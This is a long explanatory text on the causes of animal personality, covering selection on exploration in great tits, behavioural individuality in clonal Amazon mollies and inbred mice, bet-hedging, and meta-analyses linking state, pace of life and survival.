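Both a bird's surroundings and its own prospects can change. According to the asset-protection principle behind the 2007 life-history model, a bird that can expect to live longer should become more cautious. In a 2012 paper, Marion Nicolaus and colleagues reported an experiment that tested this in wild great tits at Lauwersmeer, in the northern Netherlands.

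Over three years, the researchers gave pairs small, intermediate or large broods to raise. They also changed the number of fledglings in each area and the proportion that were male. These changes affected the parents' chances of survival. *Local sex ratio affects the cost of reproduction*, a companion study, reports that parents with small broods survived better in areas with extra males. Individual birds whose chances of survival fell because of the experiment became faster explorers than those whose chances rose, as asset protection predicts.

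In the experiment, the researchers decided how many young each pair raised and compared each bird with itself, so genetic differences cannot explain the change in a bird's behaviour. Comparing different birds could not have shown the cause. If slow explorers live longer than fast ones, they may be cautious because they have more to lose, they may live longer because they are cautious, or the same genes may make them both slow and healthy.

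The experiment does not show whether birds respond to their prospects or to something else that changes with brood size, such as exhaustion. Hunger is probably not the whole explanation, because at Westerheide changes in a bird's weight did not predict changes in its exploration score. The experiment shows how birds change, but not whether their prospects differ for long enough to produce lasting differences in behaviour.

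Brood size may also affect how much young birds explore. In *Early developmental carry‐over effects on exploratory behaviour and DNA methylation*, birds from enlarged broods had higher exploration scores if they were caught longer after fledging, while the scores of birds from reduced broods did not vary with capture time. By the time of the tests, the birds from enlarged broods no longer weighed less than the others. The researchers suggest that exploring more helps underfed birds find food and catch up in growth, or is a consequence of catching up. Another possible explanation is that a poor start in life leaves a bird with less to lose.

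### Crowded woods and empty ones

Crowding could explain changes in selection in more species than beechnuts can, since the number of competitors varies almost everywhere. In *Density fluctuations represent a key process maintaining personality variation*, Nicolaus, Tinbergen and colleagues (2016) measured selection in 12 small woods at Lauwersmeer over four years. Fast explorers survived better at low densities and slow explorers at high densities. According to the Max Planck Society's *Competition favours shy tits*, the survival of fast explorers fell with density as steeply as that of slow explorers rose. Selection varied mostly because density changed between years, not because it differed between woods. The birds did not explore more slowly before crowded years or faster before uncrowded ones, as flexible birds could have.

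The University of Groningen's *The meek shall inherit the Earth* (2016) reports that Nicolaus considered this a general mechanism that could explain personality differences in many species, perhaps even in humans. But the finding that crowding favoured slow explorers at Lauwersmeer is hard to reconcile with Dingemanse's explanation for the males at Westerheide, which holds that fast explorers benefit from the crowding that follows a rich winter.

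A much larger study did not find that density was the general explanation. Mouchet, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous selection on exploration behavior within and among West European populations*, combined data on 3,551 great tits from 35 plots in five populations, including Westerheide and Lauwersmeer. For each year, they gave each bird 1 point for surviving and 0.5 for each recruit, because a recruit carries half of its parent's genes.

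On average, exploration had no effect on this score. In individual places and years it did, and the effect varied in direction as well as strength. The team estimated how much of the variation in selection came from each source:

| Source of variation in selection | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between populations | 47% |
| Differences between plots within a population | 13% |
| Differences between years, common to all populations | 19% |
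| Changes between years specific to one population | 11% |
| Changes between years specific to one plot | 9% |

Lasting differences between places therefore accounted for about 60% of the variation, and changes over time for about 40%. The first figure in the table is uncertain because it depends on only five populations, which the researchers studied in partly different years.

When the team included breeding density in the analysis, selection varied as much as before at every level. Density may still have mattered at Lauwersmeer in the years Nicolaus studied, but it does not explain why selection differs across the five populations.

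Beechnuts may still explain the changes common to all populations, since beech trees over much of Europe often produce large crops in the same years. Mouchet (2021), in *Individual variation in behaviour*, tested the role of winter food by adding some to several plots. The extra food did not change the effect of a bird's behaviour on its breeding success. But the experiment did not test for effects on survival, which gave the clearest results at Westerheide, and changes in breeding density may have hidden an effect of food. The team also tested these birds in a portable cage instead of the laboratory room. Mouchet found no correlation between scores from the two tests, so the feeding experiment may have measured a different trait.

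If fast explorers took more risks because they had less to lose, as the asset protection explanation proposes, we would expect them to die younger or to raise more young each year. Mouchet and colleagues found neither pattern in the five populations. Changing a bird's prospects can change its behaviour, but we see little sign in these data that differences in prospects explain why some great tits explore faster than others.

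### Places add, years multiply

Changing selection does not always preserve variation. Whether it does depends partly on whether selection differs between places or between years.

Suppose a population of birds lives in two woods, each with room for a fixed number of birds. Nearly all the birds are slow explorers and a few are fast. In the first wood, a young fast explorer is twice as likely as a slow one to find a place, and in the second it is half as likely. If young birds spread evenly over both woods, the number of fast explorers is multiplied by (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25 each generation. The slow explorers make up almost the whole population, so they only replace themselves, and the fast ones spread. If slow explorers were rare, they would spread for the same reason, so neither type can disappear.

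Now suppose there is only one wood, years favouring fast explorers alternate with years favouring slow ones, and no bird lives to breed twice. If the number of fast explorers doubles in one year and halves in the next, it ends up where it started, and nothing brings it back up if bad luck lowers it. If the bad years multiply it by 0.4 instead, it falls by 20% every two years and fast explorers eventually disappear. This is why, as section 1 noted, differences between years do not preserve genetic variation on their own when generations do not overlap.

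Birds that never survive best in any one winter can still do best over several, because survival chances multiply across winters. Suppose slow males have a 60% chance of surviving a poor winter and a 30% chance of surviving a rich one, fast males have the reverse, and intermediate males always have a 45% chance. An extreme male then has an 18% chance of surviving both winters, and an intermediate male has about a 20% chance. For this reason, Dingemanse expected intermediate explorers to do best at Westerheide in the long run, although they did not survive best in any single year. If so, changing selection would gradually remove the extremes instead of preserving them.

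Mouchet describes two situations in which changing selection can preserve variation. In one, individuals that carry two different versions of a gene do best over the whole series of years, so selection keeps both versions. In the other, the population contains animals of different ages. Suppose half of all adults survive each year, whatever their type, and good and bad years affect only the young. In a good year, there are on average 0.5 survivors and 1 recruit for each rare fast explorer, or 1.5 birds. In a bad year, there are 0.5 survivors and 0.25 recruits, or 0.75 birds. Over both years, fast explorers multiply by 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125. The surviving adults limit the losses in bad years, so a rare type can recover.

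This works only if bad years don't lower adult survival. Suppose instead that both types have equal numbers of recruits per bird, but fast adults have a 60% chance of surviving a good year and a 30% chance of surviving a bad one, while slow adults have the reverse. Suppose also that fast explorers are rare, so nearly all the adults are slow. In a good year, 70% of the slow adults die, which leaves room for 0.7 recruits per bird, so the fast explorers multiply by 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. In a bad year, they multiply by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Over both years they multiply by 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, so the rare type disappears.

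Great tits have overlapping generations, but the reversals in selection at Westerheide and Lauwersmeer were clearest in adult survival, so the overlap does not guarantee that these reversals preserve variation.

Differences in selection between places may also fail to explain why birds in the same wood differ. If birds rarely moved between woods, each wood could end up with only the type that does best there, even though the species as a whole would still contain both types.

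### From changing selection to lasting differences

There is good evidence that selection on exploration varies in great tits. The evidence that this changing selection keeps both fast and slow explorers in the same wood is much weaker, because none of these studies tracked genetic variation to see whether changing selection preserved it.

Place and year together explain only 4% of the variation in exploration among first-year birds in the five populations. We would expect larger differences between woods if selection had favoured different types in each for many generations and the birds had stayed where they did best. Mouchet and colleagues suggest that changes between years and movement of birds between woods counteract local adaptation. This is plausible, and such movement would also help preserve both types. But birds from different woods would also behave this similarly if the differences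 in selection were too weak or too recent to have had much effect.

Changing selection can preserve only genetic differences, and in some populations genes explain only a minor part of personality. At Lauwersmeer, lasting differences between birds account for about 42% of the variation in exploration (its repeatability), but genetic differences account for only about 10%, so genes explain roughly a quarter of the lasting differences. They explain a little over a third at Westerheide and about three quarters in the Belgian and English populations. Dingemanse's earlier estimates for Westerheide were higher, but they came from simpler comparisons between relatives, which can count the effects of a shared nest as genetic. Where the genetic part is small, most of the lasting differences need another explanation, such as conditions early in life.

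Different personality types may also coexist because each compensates for its weaknesses. Abbey-Lee and Dingemanse (2019), in *Adaptive individual variation in phenological responses to perceived predation levels*, varied how dangerous the surroundings seemed to breeding great tits. Fast explorers bred relatively late when predators seemed scarce and relatively early when they seemed common. Early breeders laid more eggs, yet fast and slow explorers raised similar numbers of young in both conditions. If birds can adjust when they breed to suit their personality, selection may act less strongly on differences in exploration than their size would suggest.

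Nguyen and Johnson (2025), in *Personality variation in a marine snail and heterogeneous selection in natural populations*, looked directly for a link between selection and the amount of personality variation in a very different animal, the wavy turban snail. They collected 1,312 snails off the coast of California and measured how far each one crawled in ten minutes in an unfamiliar tank and how soon it put out a tentacle after they prodded it into its shell. Both behaviours had a repeatability of about 0.3. The researchers then released the snails at four reefs, two on the mainland coast and two at Santa Catalina Island, and searched for them monthly for seven months. They used growth and survival to estimate how well snails with different behaviour did at each reef.

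Selection differed even between neighbouring reefs. At White Point on the mainland, snails that explored somewhat less than average did best. At Bailey's Reef, snails that explored either a lot or very little did better than those in between. Predators did not explain the difference, since both reefs had many whelks and sea stars, which hunt slowly. Young snails drift for several days before they settle, so the offspring of snails on one reef can end up on another. Under these conditions, differences in selection between places should be able to preserve variation in exploration.

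But the variation did not match the selection that Nguyen and Johnson measured. Selection for intermediate exploration, which should make snails more alike, was slightly stronger at the island than on the mainland. Yet the island snails differed more from one another than the mainland snails did, with a repeatability of 0.35 against 0.21. This is not strong evidence against the idea, because selection at two reefs over about six months may differ from the selection that has shaped a region's snails over many generations.

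## Genetically identical fish that still differ

Genes explain only part of animal personality. To find out how much individuals differ for other reasons, biologists can rear genetically identical animals in surroundings that are as similar as possible. If differences in personality came only from genes and surroundings, these animals should all behave alike.

### A fish that produces clones

The Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish, suits this test unusually well. All Amazon mollies are female and descend from a single natural cross between the Atlantic molly and the sailfin molly. A female has to mate with a male of a related species because her eggs need sperm to start developing, but her young inherit only her DNA. The male seems to have little other influence, since his identity explains little or none of the variation in the size and number of the young, according to *Paternal effects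 without paternity?*.

Newborn mollies need no parental care, so researchers can move each one to its own tank on the day it is born. They can't do this with mice, which need their mother's milk.

Clonal fish are not exactly identical, unlike two copies of a language model. Mutations still occur, and the LMU Munich press release *How a clonal fish avoids genetic decay* (2026) describes how one stretch of the molly's DNA can overwrite a similar one. The resulting differences within a lineage are probably small, but no experiment with these fish can rule them out completely.

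### Reared alone or with siblings

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, took 12 newborn fish from each of eight broods, whose mothers were all sisters from one brood. A third of the young lived alone from birth, a third lived alone after 7 days with three siblings, and a third lived alone after 28 days with three siblings. The isolated fish could not see each other, but water passed between their compartments because fish that grow up without any sign of others can develop abnormal behaviour.

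At seven weeks, the team tested each of the 94 surviving fish four times, every other day, measuring how far it swam in five minutes in an unfamiliar round tank. Repeatability was 0.35 both for fish that had always lived alone and for those that had spent a week with siblings, and 0.29 for those that had spent four weeks with siblings. So clones reared alone were about as consistent as animals are on average, although the plausible range for their repeatability was wide, from 0.13 to 0.52.

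The team expected company to matter, since animals in a group can take on different roles or form a hierarchy, but it made no clear difference. However, even the fish that had the most company spent three weeks alone before the tests, which may have erased some effects of group life.

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had matched body sizes to the wrong fish. In the corrected data, smaller fish were slightly more active, but the main results did not change.

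### From the first day of life

Tests at seven weeks cannot show when the differences began. For *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) therefore put newborn mollies in identical compartments and photographed them every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for ten weeks. They obtained complete records for 26 fish from eight mothers.

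On the first day, the repeatability of swimming speed was already 0.65, with a plausible range from 0.48 to 0.80. We can't compare this directly with the 0.35 in the earlier experiment, because each new measurement summarized an hour of swimming, which smooths out brief changes, and all 11 came from the same day. A fish that was still reacting to the move into its tank could therefore count as consistently slow. But a passing reaction can't fully explain the differences between fish, because speed in the first week predicted speed in the tenth.

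Over the ten weeks, the differences between the fish gradually widened, and their behaviour became easier to predict. A fish's speed in any week predicted its speed the next week well, but it predicted speed five weeks ahead better in older fish than in younger ones.

Body size did not explain these differences. Some fish were consistently larger than others, with a repeatability of 0.57, but size and growth together accounted for less than 1% of the variation in speed over the ten weeks.

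### Three explanations

If genes and surroundings are the same, at least three other processes could make the fish differ. Tiny differences in experience could grow through feedback between behaviour and state. Chance events in the cells of a growing embryo could produce slightly different brains or bodies. Or mothers could affect their young before birth, for example through hormones, nutrients or chemical marks on DNA that change how active a gene is. In their simplest forms, these explanations predict different patterns:

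| | First day | Siblings | Later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from tiny differences | Fish almost alike | As different as fish from different mothers | Differences widen |
| Chance in development before birth | Fish differ | As different as fish from different mothers | Differences last |
| Effects of the mother | Fish differ | More alike than fish from different mothers | Differences last or fade |

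None of the three explanations fully fits the 2022 experiment. The fish differed on the first day, which feedback alone does not predict, and then diverged further, which an influence before birth alone does not predict. Chance in development followed by feedback looked like the best explanation because mothers did not seem to matter. But a mother may also give some of her eggs more nutrients than others, which would make her young differ from each other, and an experiment that only compares broods would miss this influence.

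Events just after birth could also have contributed to the differences. The fish were born around dawn, and the researchers moved them later that morning, so they may have had different experiences in their first hours.

### When the mother matters

In a larger experiment, reported in *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) tracked 107 clonal mollies from 13 mothers for their first four weeks. Half of each brood lived in water that flowed through the tank of a cichlid, a predatory fish. Twice a week the team fed the cichlid a small molly, so that the water also carried the chemicals that injured fish release.

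The team measured swimming speed and how much time each fish spent near a refuge. The variation in the two behaviours came from very different sources:

| Source of variation | Swimming speed | Refuge use |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between mothers' offspring | 66% | 2% |
| Differences between individuals with the same mother | 6% | 27% |
| Changes within individuals | about 28% | about 71% |

Mothers therefore explained most of the variation in speed, although their share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 89%. The team had tracked the mothers for a week before breeding, and a mother's speed did not predict her offspring's. This counts against a genetic difference between the mothers as the cause, unless it affects only young fish. Something in the eggs is a likelier explanation, but the mothers' share may also include the effects of anything else that siblings had in common, such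 as the tank where they were born.

Gallagher and colleagues suggest that the 2022 experiment missed the mothers' influence because it had fewer fish and fewer mothers. With about three fish per mother, this is possible. But in the 2022 data, a fish's own identity predicted its speed far better than its mother's identity did, so siblings must have differed more in that experiment than in the new one. The mothers in the two experiments may also have differed in ways that neither team measured.

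The predator's scent made the fish swim slightly more slowly and stay closer to the refuge, but it did not change how much individuals differed. The researchers conclude that the differences begin before birth. The mothers' influence on speed supports this. The evidence is weaker for refuge use, because mothers hardly mattered and repeatability started low, then rose above 0.5 within four weeks. Repeatability rose partly because each fish became less erratic after the first week. Lasting differences may have existed from birth but been hard to detect while the fish were erratic, or they may have developed later. The scent would also have left the amount of variation unchanged if feedback worked equally well with and without it.

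### What is left for feedback

Feedback multiplies a difference that already exists. If two fish differ in speed by 0.1 centimetres per second at birth and by 2 at ten weeks, feedback could explain nearly all of the final difference. If they differ by 1 at birth and reach the same final difference, it can explain at most half. It also can't explain which fish is faster, because that was already true before feedback began. A model in which animals start out identical and gradually become different is therefore incomplete for these fish, even if the process it describes is real.

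Feedback could explain the widening, but differences can also widen without it. Suppose the variance in speed starts at 4, and each week chance changes in the fish's brains or bodies add 1, whatever the fish have done before. The variance is then 9 after five weeks and 14 after ten. The correlation between speed at two ages is the square root of the ratio of the earlier variance to the later one. It is √(4/9), or 0.67, between birth and week five, and √(9/14), or 0.80, between weeks five and ten. Differences widen and behaviour becomes more predictable with age, as in the 2022 experiment, but without any feedback.

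A feedback loop through food and growth probably doesn't explain why the differences between the fish widened in that experiment, because all the fish received the same ration and size had almost no effect on speed. Feedback loops through experience or physical fitness remain possible.

Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, followed 34 clones for 280 days and measured 2,522 of their offspring. Some fish consistently had larger young than others, with a repeatability of 0.40, and some had larger broods, with a repeatability of 0.18. Fish that spent more time feeding in their first four weeks grew larger, and larger fish had larger young, so behavioural differences between clones can affect reproduction. Early activity had no such effect, but the food was always in the same place, so an active fish gained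 nothing by searching. The experiment also doesn't show that size affects feeding in turn, which would be needed for a feedback loop between the two.

Differences between clones can widen, shrink or stay stable over time. In *Predator exposure early in life shapes behavioral development and individual variation* (2024), Scherer, Laskowski and colleagues separated young clones at two weeks of age and observed them at feeding times for four weeks. In fish that never saw a predator, differences in feeding time widened, while differences in activity shrank. The fish also became less active overall, which left less room for them to differ in activity. Fish that could see a live cichlid whenever they fed were often more alike, and the differences between them stayed stable.

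This result suggests that surroundings after birth can affect how much clones differ, but Gallagher and colleagues found no such effect. The fish in the 2024 experiment saw the predator rather than smelling it, and the researchers recorded them only while food was available. The effect of danger may depend on such details.

Ehlman, Scherer and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental arcs of plasticity in whole movement repertoires of a clonal fish*, tracked 45 clones and found that the variety of each fish's movements increased for about 17 days before it declined. This is another difficulty for models in which animals learn about their surroundings. Those models predict that a fish in a stable tank should behave most flexibly at birth, when it knows least, and then settle into habits. Newborn fish may behave as if predators were near until they learn otherwise, or they may not yet be able to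 make the full range of movements. Either way, a model that starts with an untaught but fully capable animal leaves out something important about the first two weeks.

### Forty mice in one enclosure

Feedback plays a larger role in the best-known mammal experiment. In 2013, Freund and colleagues kept 40 young female mice from an inbred strain for three months in a large enclosure with several levels, tubes and nest boxes. Twenty antennas recorded where each mouse went, and the team used these records to calculate "roaming entropy", which is high if a mouse spreads its time evenly over the enclosure and low if it keeps to a few places, however much it runs about. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints their paper with explanations.

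The team divided the three months into four periods and added up each mouse's scores. From the first period to the last, the variance in these running totals increased 22-fold. This figure exaggerates how far the mice diverged. If every mouse had kept the same score throughout, each total would have quadrupled, and the variance would have increased 16-fold without any divergence. A later experiment with 38 mice, *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, avoids this problem by using a separate average for each period. It also found that differences grew, as some mice continued to roam widely while others gradually kept to fewer places.

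In the 2013 experiment, how much a mouse roamed in the first period did not significantly predict how quickly its roaming total increased afterwards, whereas the fish's behaviour in the first week predicted their behaviour in the tenth. The differences among the mice therefore seem to result more from life in the enclosure.

Mice that roamed more widely had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation in new neurons. How much the mice moved was not related to the number of new neurons. The correlation with roaming suggests that exploring adds neurons, which in turn encourage more exploring, but the experiment does not establish either effect because a correlation measured at the end cannot show which came first.

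In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) compared 40 inbred mice in an enriched enclosure with 40 in ordinary cages. The enriched mice differed more from one another in new neurons and in some measures of exploration, but not in body weight or blood chemistry. A complex environment can therefore widen differences in brain and behaviour without making animals more variable in general. However, the number of new neurons did not correlate with any of the behaviours tested. The review *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* leaves open whether new neurons help cause the divergence.

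The mice also lived together, so each had different companions and encounters. Freund, Brandmaier and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exploratory activity and social individuality in genetically identical mice*, watched 40 more mice in a parallel enclosure to see how roaming was related to social life. The correlation between a mouse's total roaming and how often it sniffed or approached others varied across three rounds of observations, from 0.39 to −0.49 to −0.11.

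The mice may also have differed from the start. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* reports that maternal care varies among inbred mice and correlates with their pups' behaviour and formation of new neurons. Freund's team took mice from as many litters as possible, which limits any one mother's influence but does not make the mice's early lives the same.

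### Randomness as a way of spreading risk

If chance makes clones differ, natural selection may have been unable to prevent it. But selection could also favour randomness as a form of bet-hedging, because a mother that cannot predict the conditions her young will face may do better if they are not all alike.

Suppose safe and dangerous years alternate. In a safe year, each active fish leaves on average 2 surviving offspring and each cautious fish leaves 0.4. In a dangerous year, the numbers are reversed. Over two years, a family line of active fish multiplies by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so it shrinks, and a line of cautious fish shrinks just as fast. A line that is half active and half cautious in every generation grows, multiplying by 1.2 each year and by 1.44 over two. In a clonal species, a line can keep producing this mixture only if the same genes can produce both types.

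If half of each line's fish met danger and half met safety every year, a mixture would have no advantage, because results multiply across years but average out across places (section 5).

As in the hawk-dove game, a mixture of behaviors doesn't require lasting types. If a fish that was active half the time left 1.2 offspring in either kind of year, a line of such fish would do just as well as a line of siblings that differed. Lasting differences between siblings are better only if a fish does worse by dividing its time, for example because a few outings in a dangerous year are enough to get it eaten.

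Selection can favour randomness in behaviour only if some genotypes produce more of it than others. In *Behavioral individuality reveals genetic control of phenotypic variability*, Ayroles, Buchanan and colleagues (2014) found that genetically identical fruit flies differ from one another more in some genotypes than in others. One of the genes involved, *Ten-a*, suggests that a brain region that helps to coordinate movement plays a role. Selection could therefore increase or reduce the randomness, but the study does not show that selection has favoured more of it.

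The evidence from mollies is also inconclusive. Bierbach and colleagues noted that their clones varied about as much as Atlantic mollies, which reproduce sexually, did in similar tests. We would expect this if randomness made up for the clones' lack of genetic variety, but also if genes had little influence on swimming in either species. In the 2026 experiment, siblings swam at similar speeds, so a mother was not spreading much risk within her brood through differences in speed, though sisters with the same genes could still spread it between their broods. Refuge use is a better candidate for bet-hedging within a brood, because siblings differed in it and it probably affects how often predators catch them.

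Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Nature and nurture or neither?* describes a project led by Laskowski, due to run until September 2028, on whether chance in development produces meaningful variation in behaviour. A direct test of bet-hedging would compare clonal lines whose young differ a lot with lines whose young are similar, over several generations in which danger comes and goes unpredictably. If bet-hedging works, the numbers of the more varied lines should grow faster over the whole period, even if some uniform lines do better in each generation.

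## What pooled studies say about state and personality

Even clones reared in near-identical tanks behave differently, so state can't fully explain animal personality. Biologists use meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, to find out how much state explains across species.

In 2018, Petri Niemelä and Niels Dingemanse pooled studies that compared animals' behaviour with their intrinsic state, meaning bodily features such as metabolic rate, hormone levels, weight and size. Bolder, more aggressive, more active or more exploratory animals tended to have higher metabolic rates, higher hormone levels and bigger bodies. But state and behaviour shared only about 5% of the variation between individuals.

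A figure of 5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If we picked two animals at random, the one with the higher metabolic rate would be bolder about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if metabolic rate and boldness were unrelated. Niemelä and Dingemanse also found that only 22% of the studies that claimed to measure this kind of link did. Most of the others had confused two different correlations.

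### Differences between animals and changes within them

Fat and boldness, for example, can go together in two ways. Animals that are fatter than others on average may also be bolder on average, which is a correlation between individuals. Or each animal may be bolder on days when it is fatter than usual, which is a correlation within individuals. Theories of personality, like the definition of a syndrome, concern the correlation between individuals. A study that measures each animal once gets a mixture:

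r = r(between) × √(R₁R₂) + r(within) × √((1 − R₁)(1 − R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the repeatabilities of the state and the behaviour. If both are 0.36, close to the average for behaviour, the mixture is 0.36 × r(between) + 0.64 × r(within). For example, fatter animals might be bolder (a correlation of 0.5 between individuals), while each animal is bolder when it is thinner than usual (−0.3 within individuals). The mixture is then 0.18 − 0.19 = −0.01, and a researcher who measured each animal once would conclude that fat and boldness are unrelated. If the correlation were instead zero between individuals and 0.5 within them, the researcher would find 0.32 and might mistake a temporary effect for personality.

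Moiron Cacharron (2018), in *Adaptive causes of among-individual differences in behaviour from theory to data*, tested whether great tits that make decisions quickly make more mistakes. Birds that were faster on average were wrong more often, but the same bird was no more likely to be wrong when it decided faster than usual. When the analysis ignored which bird had made each decision, it showed no trade-off between speed and accuracy.

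Body condition may be another example. Moran and colleagues pooled 126 feeding studies and found that animals in poor condition took about 26% more risks than those in good condition. Yet Niemelä and Dingemanse found that heavier individuals tended to be bolder. Hunger may make any animal take more risks, while animals that are heavy all their lives may be bold for another reason, such as being better at escaping. The two results may also differ because weight reflects body size as well as fat.

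### Fast and slow lives

The pace-of-life hypothesis is that state, behaviour and lifespan are linked. "Fast" individuals are expected to grow quickly, breed early and die young, while "slow" ones do the opposite. Fast individuals should also have higher metabolic rates and weaker immune responses, and behave more boldly. The reasoning is that resources are limited, so an animal that puts more into early reproduction has less left for staying alive, and taking risks helps it get the food it needs to grow and breed quickly.

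Ricklefs and Wikelski proposed the hypothesis in 2002 to explain differences between species and populations. In 2010, Réale and colleagues extended it to individuals within a population. The 2007 model of thorough and superficial explorers is one of the few mathematical treatments of the idea.

Royauté, Berdal and colleagues (2018), in *Paceless life?*, pooled 179 correlations from 42 studies within species. They gave each correlation a positive sign if it agreed with the hypothesis and a negative sign if it did not:

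| Correlations included | Average | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.14 |
| Invertebrates | 0.23 | 0.07 to 0.37 |
| Vertebrates | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 |
| Females only | −0.16 | −0.30 to 0.00 |
| Males only | 0.01 | −0.13 to 0.15 |
| Between and within individuals mixed | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Genetic | −0.09 | −0.17 to −0.01 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against the hypothesis. Because it is about lasting differences between individuals, support should be clearest in genetic correlations, which compare the inherited parts of two traits. But the average genetic correlation was slightly negative, and support was stronger in correlations that also included day-to-day changes. The average correlation between individuals was positive but very small, and could plausibly be zero.

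Real links that point in different directions can average out to near zero. The typical correlation with metabolic rate was 0.35 for exploration and −0.23 for boldness. But these figures come from only 8 and 15 estimates, respectively, and many of the species appear in only one study, so they are better treated as suggestions for new studies than as findings. The links with growth rate (0.23) and hormone levels (0.18) were better supported.

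Royauté and colleagues considered several reasons why the data might not support the hypothesis even if it were true. About half the estimates came from laboratories, where animals usually have as much food as they want and so may not face the trade-off, but field studies did not support the hypothesis any better. Researchers also measure the same trait in conflicting ways. In many tests, an animal that visits more parts of an arena counts as a fast explorer, though it could equally be a thorough one, which would make it slow under the hypothesis. This could weaken the correlations for exploration, but it cannot explain why those for immune response were also close to zero.

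A real trade-off might also be hidden if some animals obtain more resources than others. Suppose a bold animal finds 20 units of food and puts 70% into reproduction, leaving 6 units for maintaining its body. A shy animal finds 8 units and puts 30% into reproduction, leaving 5.6. Both face the same trade-off between reproduction and survival, but the bold animal has more for both because it found more food. *Animal personality in multiple stressor environments* cites a later meta-analysis suggesting that differences in how much animals obtain matter more than differences in how they divide it.

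### Whether bold animals die sooner

If bold animals accept more danger, they should die younger. Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä (2020) tested this between individuals in *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival*. Only three of the 100 papers that reached the last stage of their search had separated differences between animals from changes within them, so the team asked other researchers for their original data and recalculated the correlations between behaviour and survival, obtaining 125 from 24 species. They counted an animal as risk-prone if it was bolder, more active, more aggressive or more exploratory than others, or less docile.

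Risk-prone animals did not die sooner than cautious ones. The average correlation between risk-taking and survival was 0.07 (plausible range −0.11 to 0.20). In the wild, risk-prone animals lived longer, with a correlation of 0.16 (plausible range 0.02 to 0.31).

Bold animals may be easier to find again, which would make them seem to survive better. To limit this bias, Moiron and colleagues included wild studies only if the population was closed, or if researchers found nearly all the survivors or observed deaths. Their preferred explanation is that risk-prone animals in the wild get more food and are in better condition, which more than makes up for the extra danger.

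This is a problem for asset protection as a general explanation of personality, because animals that are bold because they have poor prospects, and that face more danger as a result, should not outlive the others. It fits better with state-dependent safety, in which animals are bold because they are strong. But asset protection concerns future reproduction, which depends on more than survival. An animal on a poor territory could live long but expect few offspring, and so have little to lose. In some species, boldness does shorten life. In a study of radio-tagged roach, a freshwater fish, cormorants ate more of the bold ones.

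An earlier meta-analysis, by Smith and Blumstein in 2008, had found that bold animals survived less well and exploratory ones better. Moiron and colleagues consider the two results impossible to compare, because the older study did not separate the two kinds of correlation. This explanation is not convincing. An animal's survival is a single fact about it, with no variation within the individual, so the formula above reduces to

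r = r(between) × √R

where R is the repeatability of the behaviour. With a repeatability of 0.36, measuring each animal once would make a correlation of 0.20 look like 0.12, but would not turn a negative correlation into a positive one. The exception is if whatever made an animal bold on the day of the test, such as hunger, also affected how long it lived. It seems more likely that the results differ because the two meta-analyses covered different studies, or because the newer one put boldness and exploration together although they may affect survival in opposite ways.

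Behaviour could affect survival in every species and still show no average effect, if the effects were positive in some species and negative in others. Moiron and colleagues therefore also estimated the typical size of the correlation, ignoring its sign. In the preprint this was 0.21, which means that behaviour accounted for 4.4% of the variation in survival. Niemelä and Dingemanse calculated their 5% for state in the same way. An average that ignores signs is always above zero, so neither figure alone is proof of an effect. But the survival results varied more between studies than sampling error would produce, which suggests that some of the effects are real and depend on the species or the surroundings.

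### The inherited half

In 2015, Dochtermann and colleagues pooled 70 estimates of how much of personality is genetic. On average, genetic differences accounted for 52% of the lasting differences between individuals, with a standard error of 9 percentage points. Edwards, Burke and Dugdale (2017), in *Repeatable and heritable behavioural variation in a wild cooperative breeder*, contrast this with the usual measure of heritability, which averages 26% for behaviour. It is lower because it divides the genetic variance by all the variation in behaviour, including day-to-day changes. If 37% of the variation lies between individuals and half of that is genetic, about 19% of the total is genetic.

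The roughly half of personality differences that is genetic can still work through state, since genes affect body size and metabolism. The other half need not come from state, because it includes lasting effects of chance during development, like those that may make clones differ. But this split limits what any single theory can explain. If animals differ only because feedback amplified early luck, their differences should not be inherited, so this kind of feedback can't explain the genetic half. Changing selection preserves only genetic differences, so it can't explain the rest.

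### Can state-based theory be rescued?

One defence of state-dependent explanations is that researchers have measured the wrong states, and it has some support. *Body length rather than routine metabolic rate and body condition* reports that activity and risk-taking in young zebrafish varied with body length, but not with metabolic rate or condition. A study of metabolism alone would have missed the link. Pooled studies also disagree about which states matter. Using data on birds, Holtmann, Lagisz and Nakagawa (2017) concluded that metabolic rates were a likely mediator and hormone levels were not (*Metabolic rates, and not hormone levels, are a likely mediator*), whereas hormone levels were relatively well supported in the tests of pace of life.

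Because "state" is a broad term (section 1), this defence is testable only when researchers name the state in advance. In *Multilevel repeatability shows selection may act on both personality and predictability*, Cornwell, Mitchell and colleagues found that neither individuals' average behaviour nor how much they varied around that average depended on the states measured.

The idea that several states act together is easier to test. Suppose large animals are bolder because they are safer, while fat animals are more cautious because they have more to lose. Suppose also that size and fat affect boldness equally strongly, that nothing else affects it, and that large animals are usually fat, with a correlation of 0.8. The two effects then mostly cancel out. A study that measured only size or only fat would explain 10% of the variation in boldness, while a study that measured both would explain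 all of it.

Moiron Cacharron looked for such a combination in wild great tits in spring. Wing, leg and bill length indicated a bird's size, and body mass indicated its energy reserves. Aggression and exploration together formed a general tendency to take risks, which was related to both size and reserves. This is consistent with both state-dependent safety and asset protection. Other researchers could do the same with existing data if they measured several states in the same animals. They could also look for curved relationships. If the thinnest animals take more risks because they are desperate, and the fattest because they are strong, the linear correlation may be zero even though state matters a great deal.

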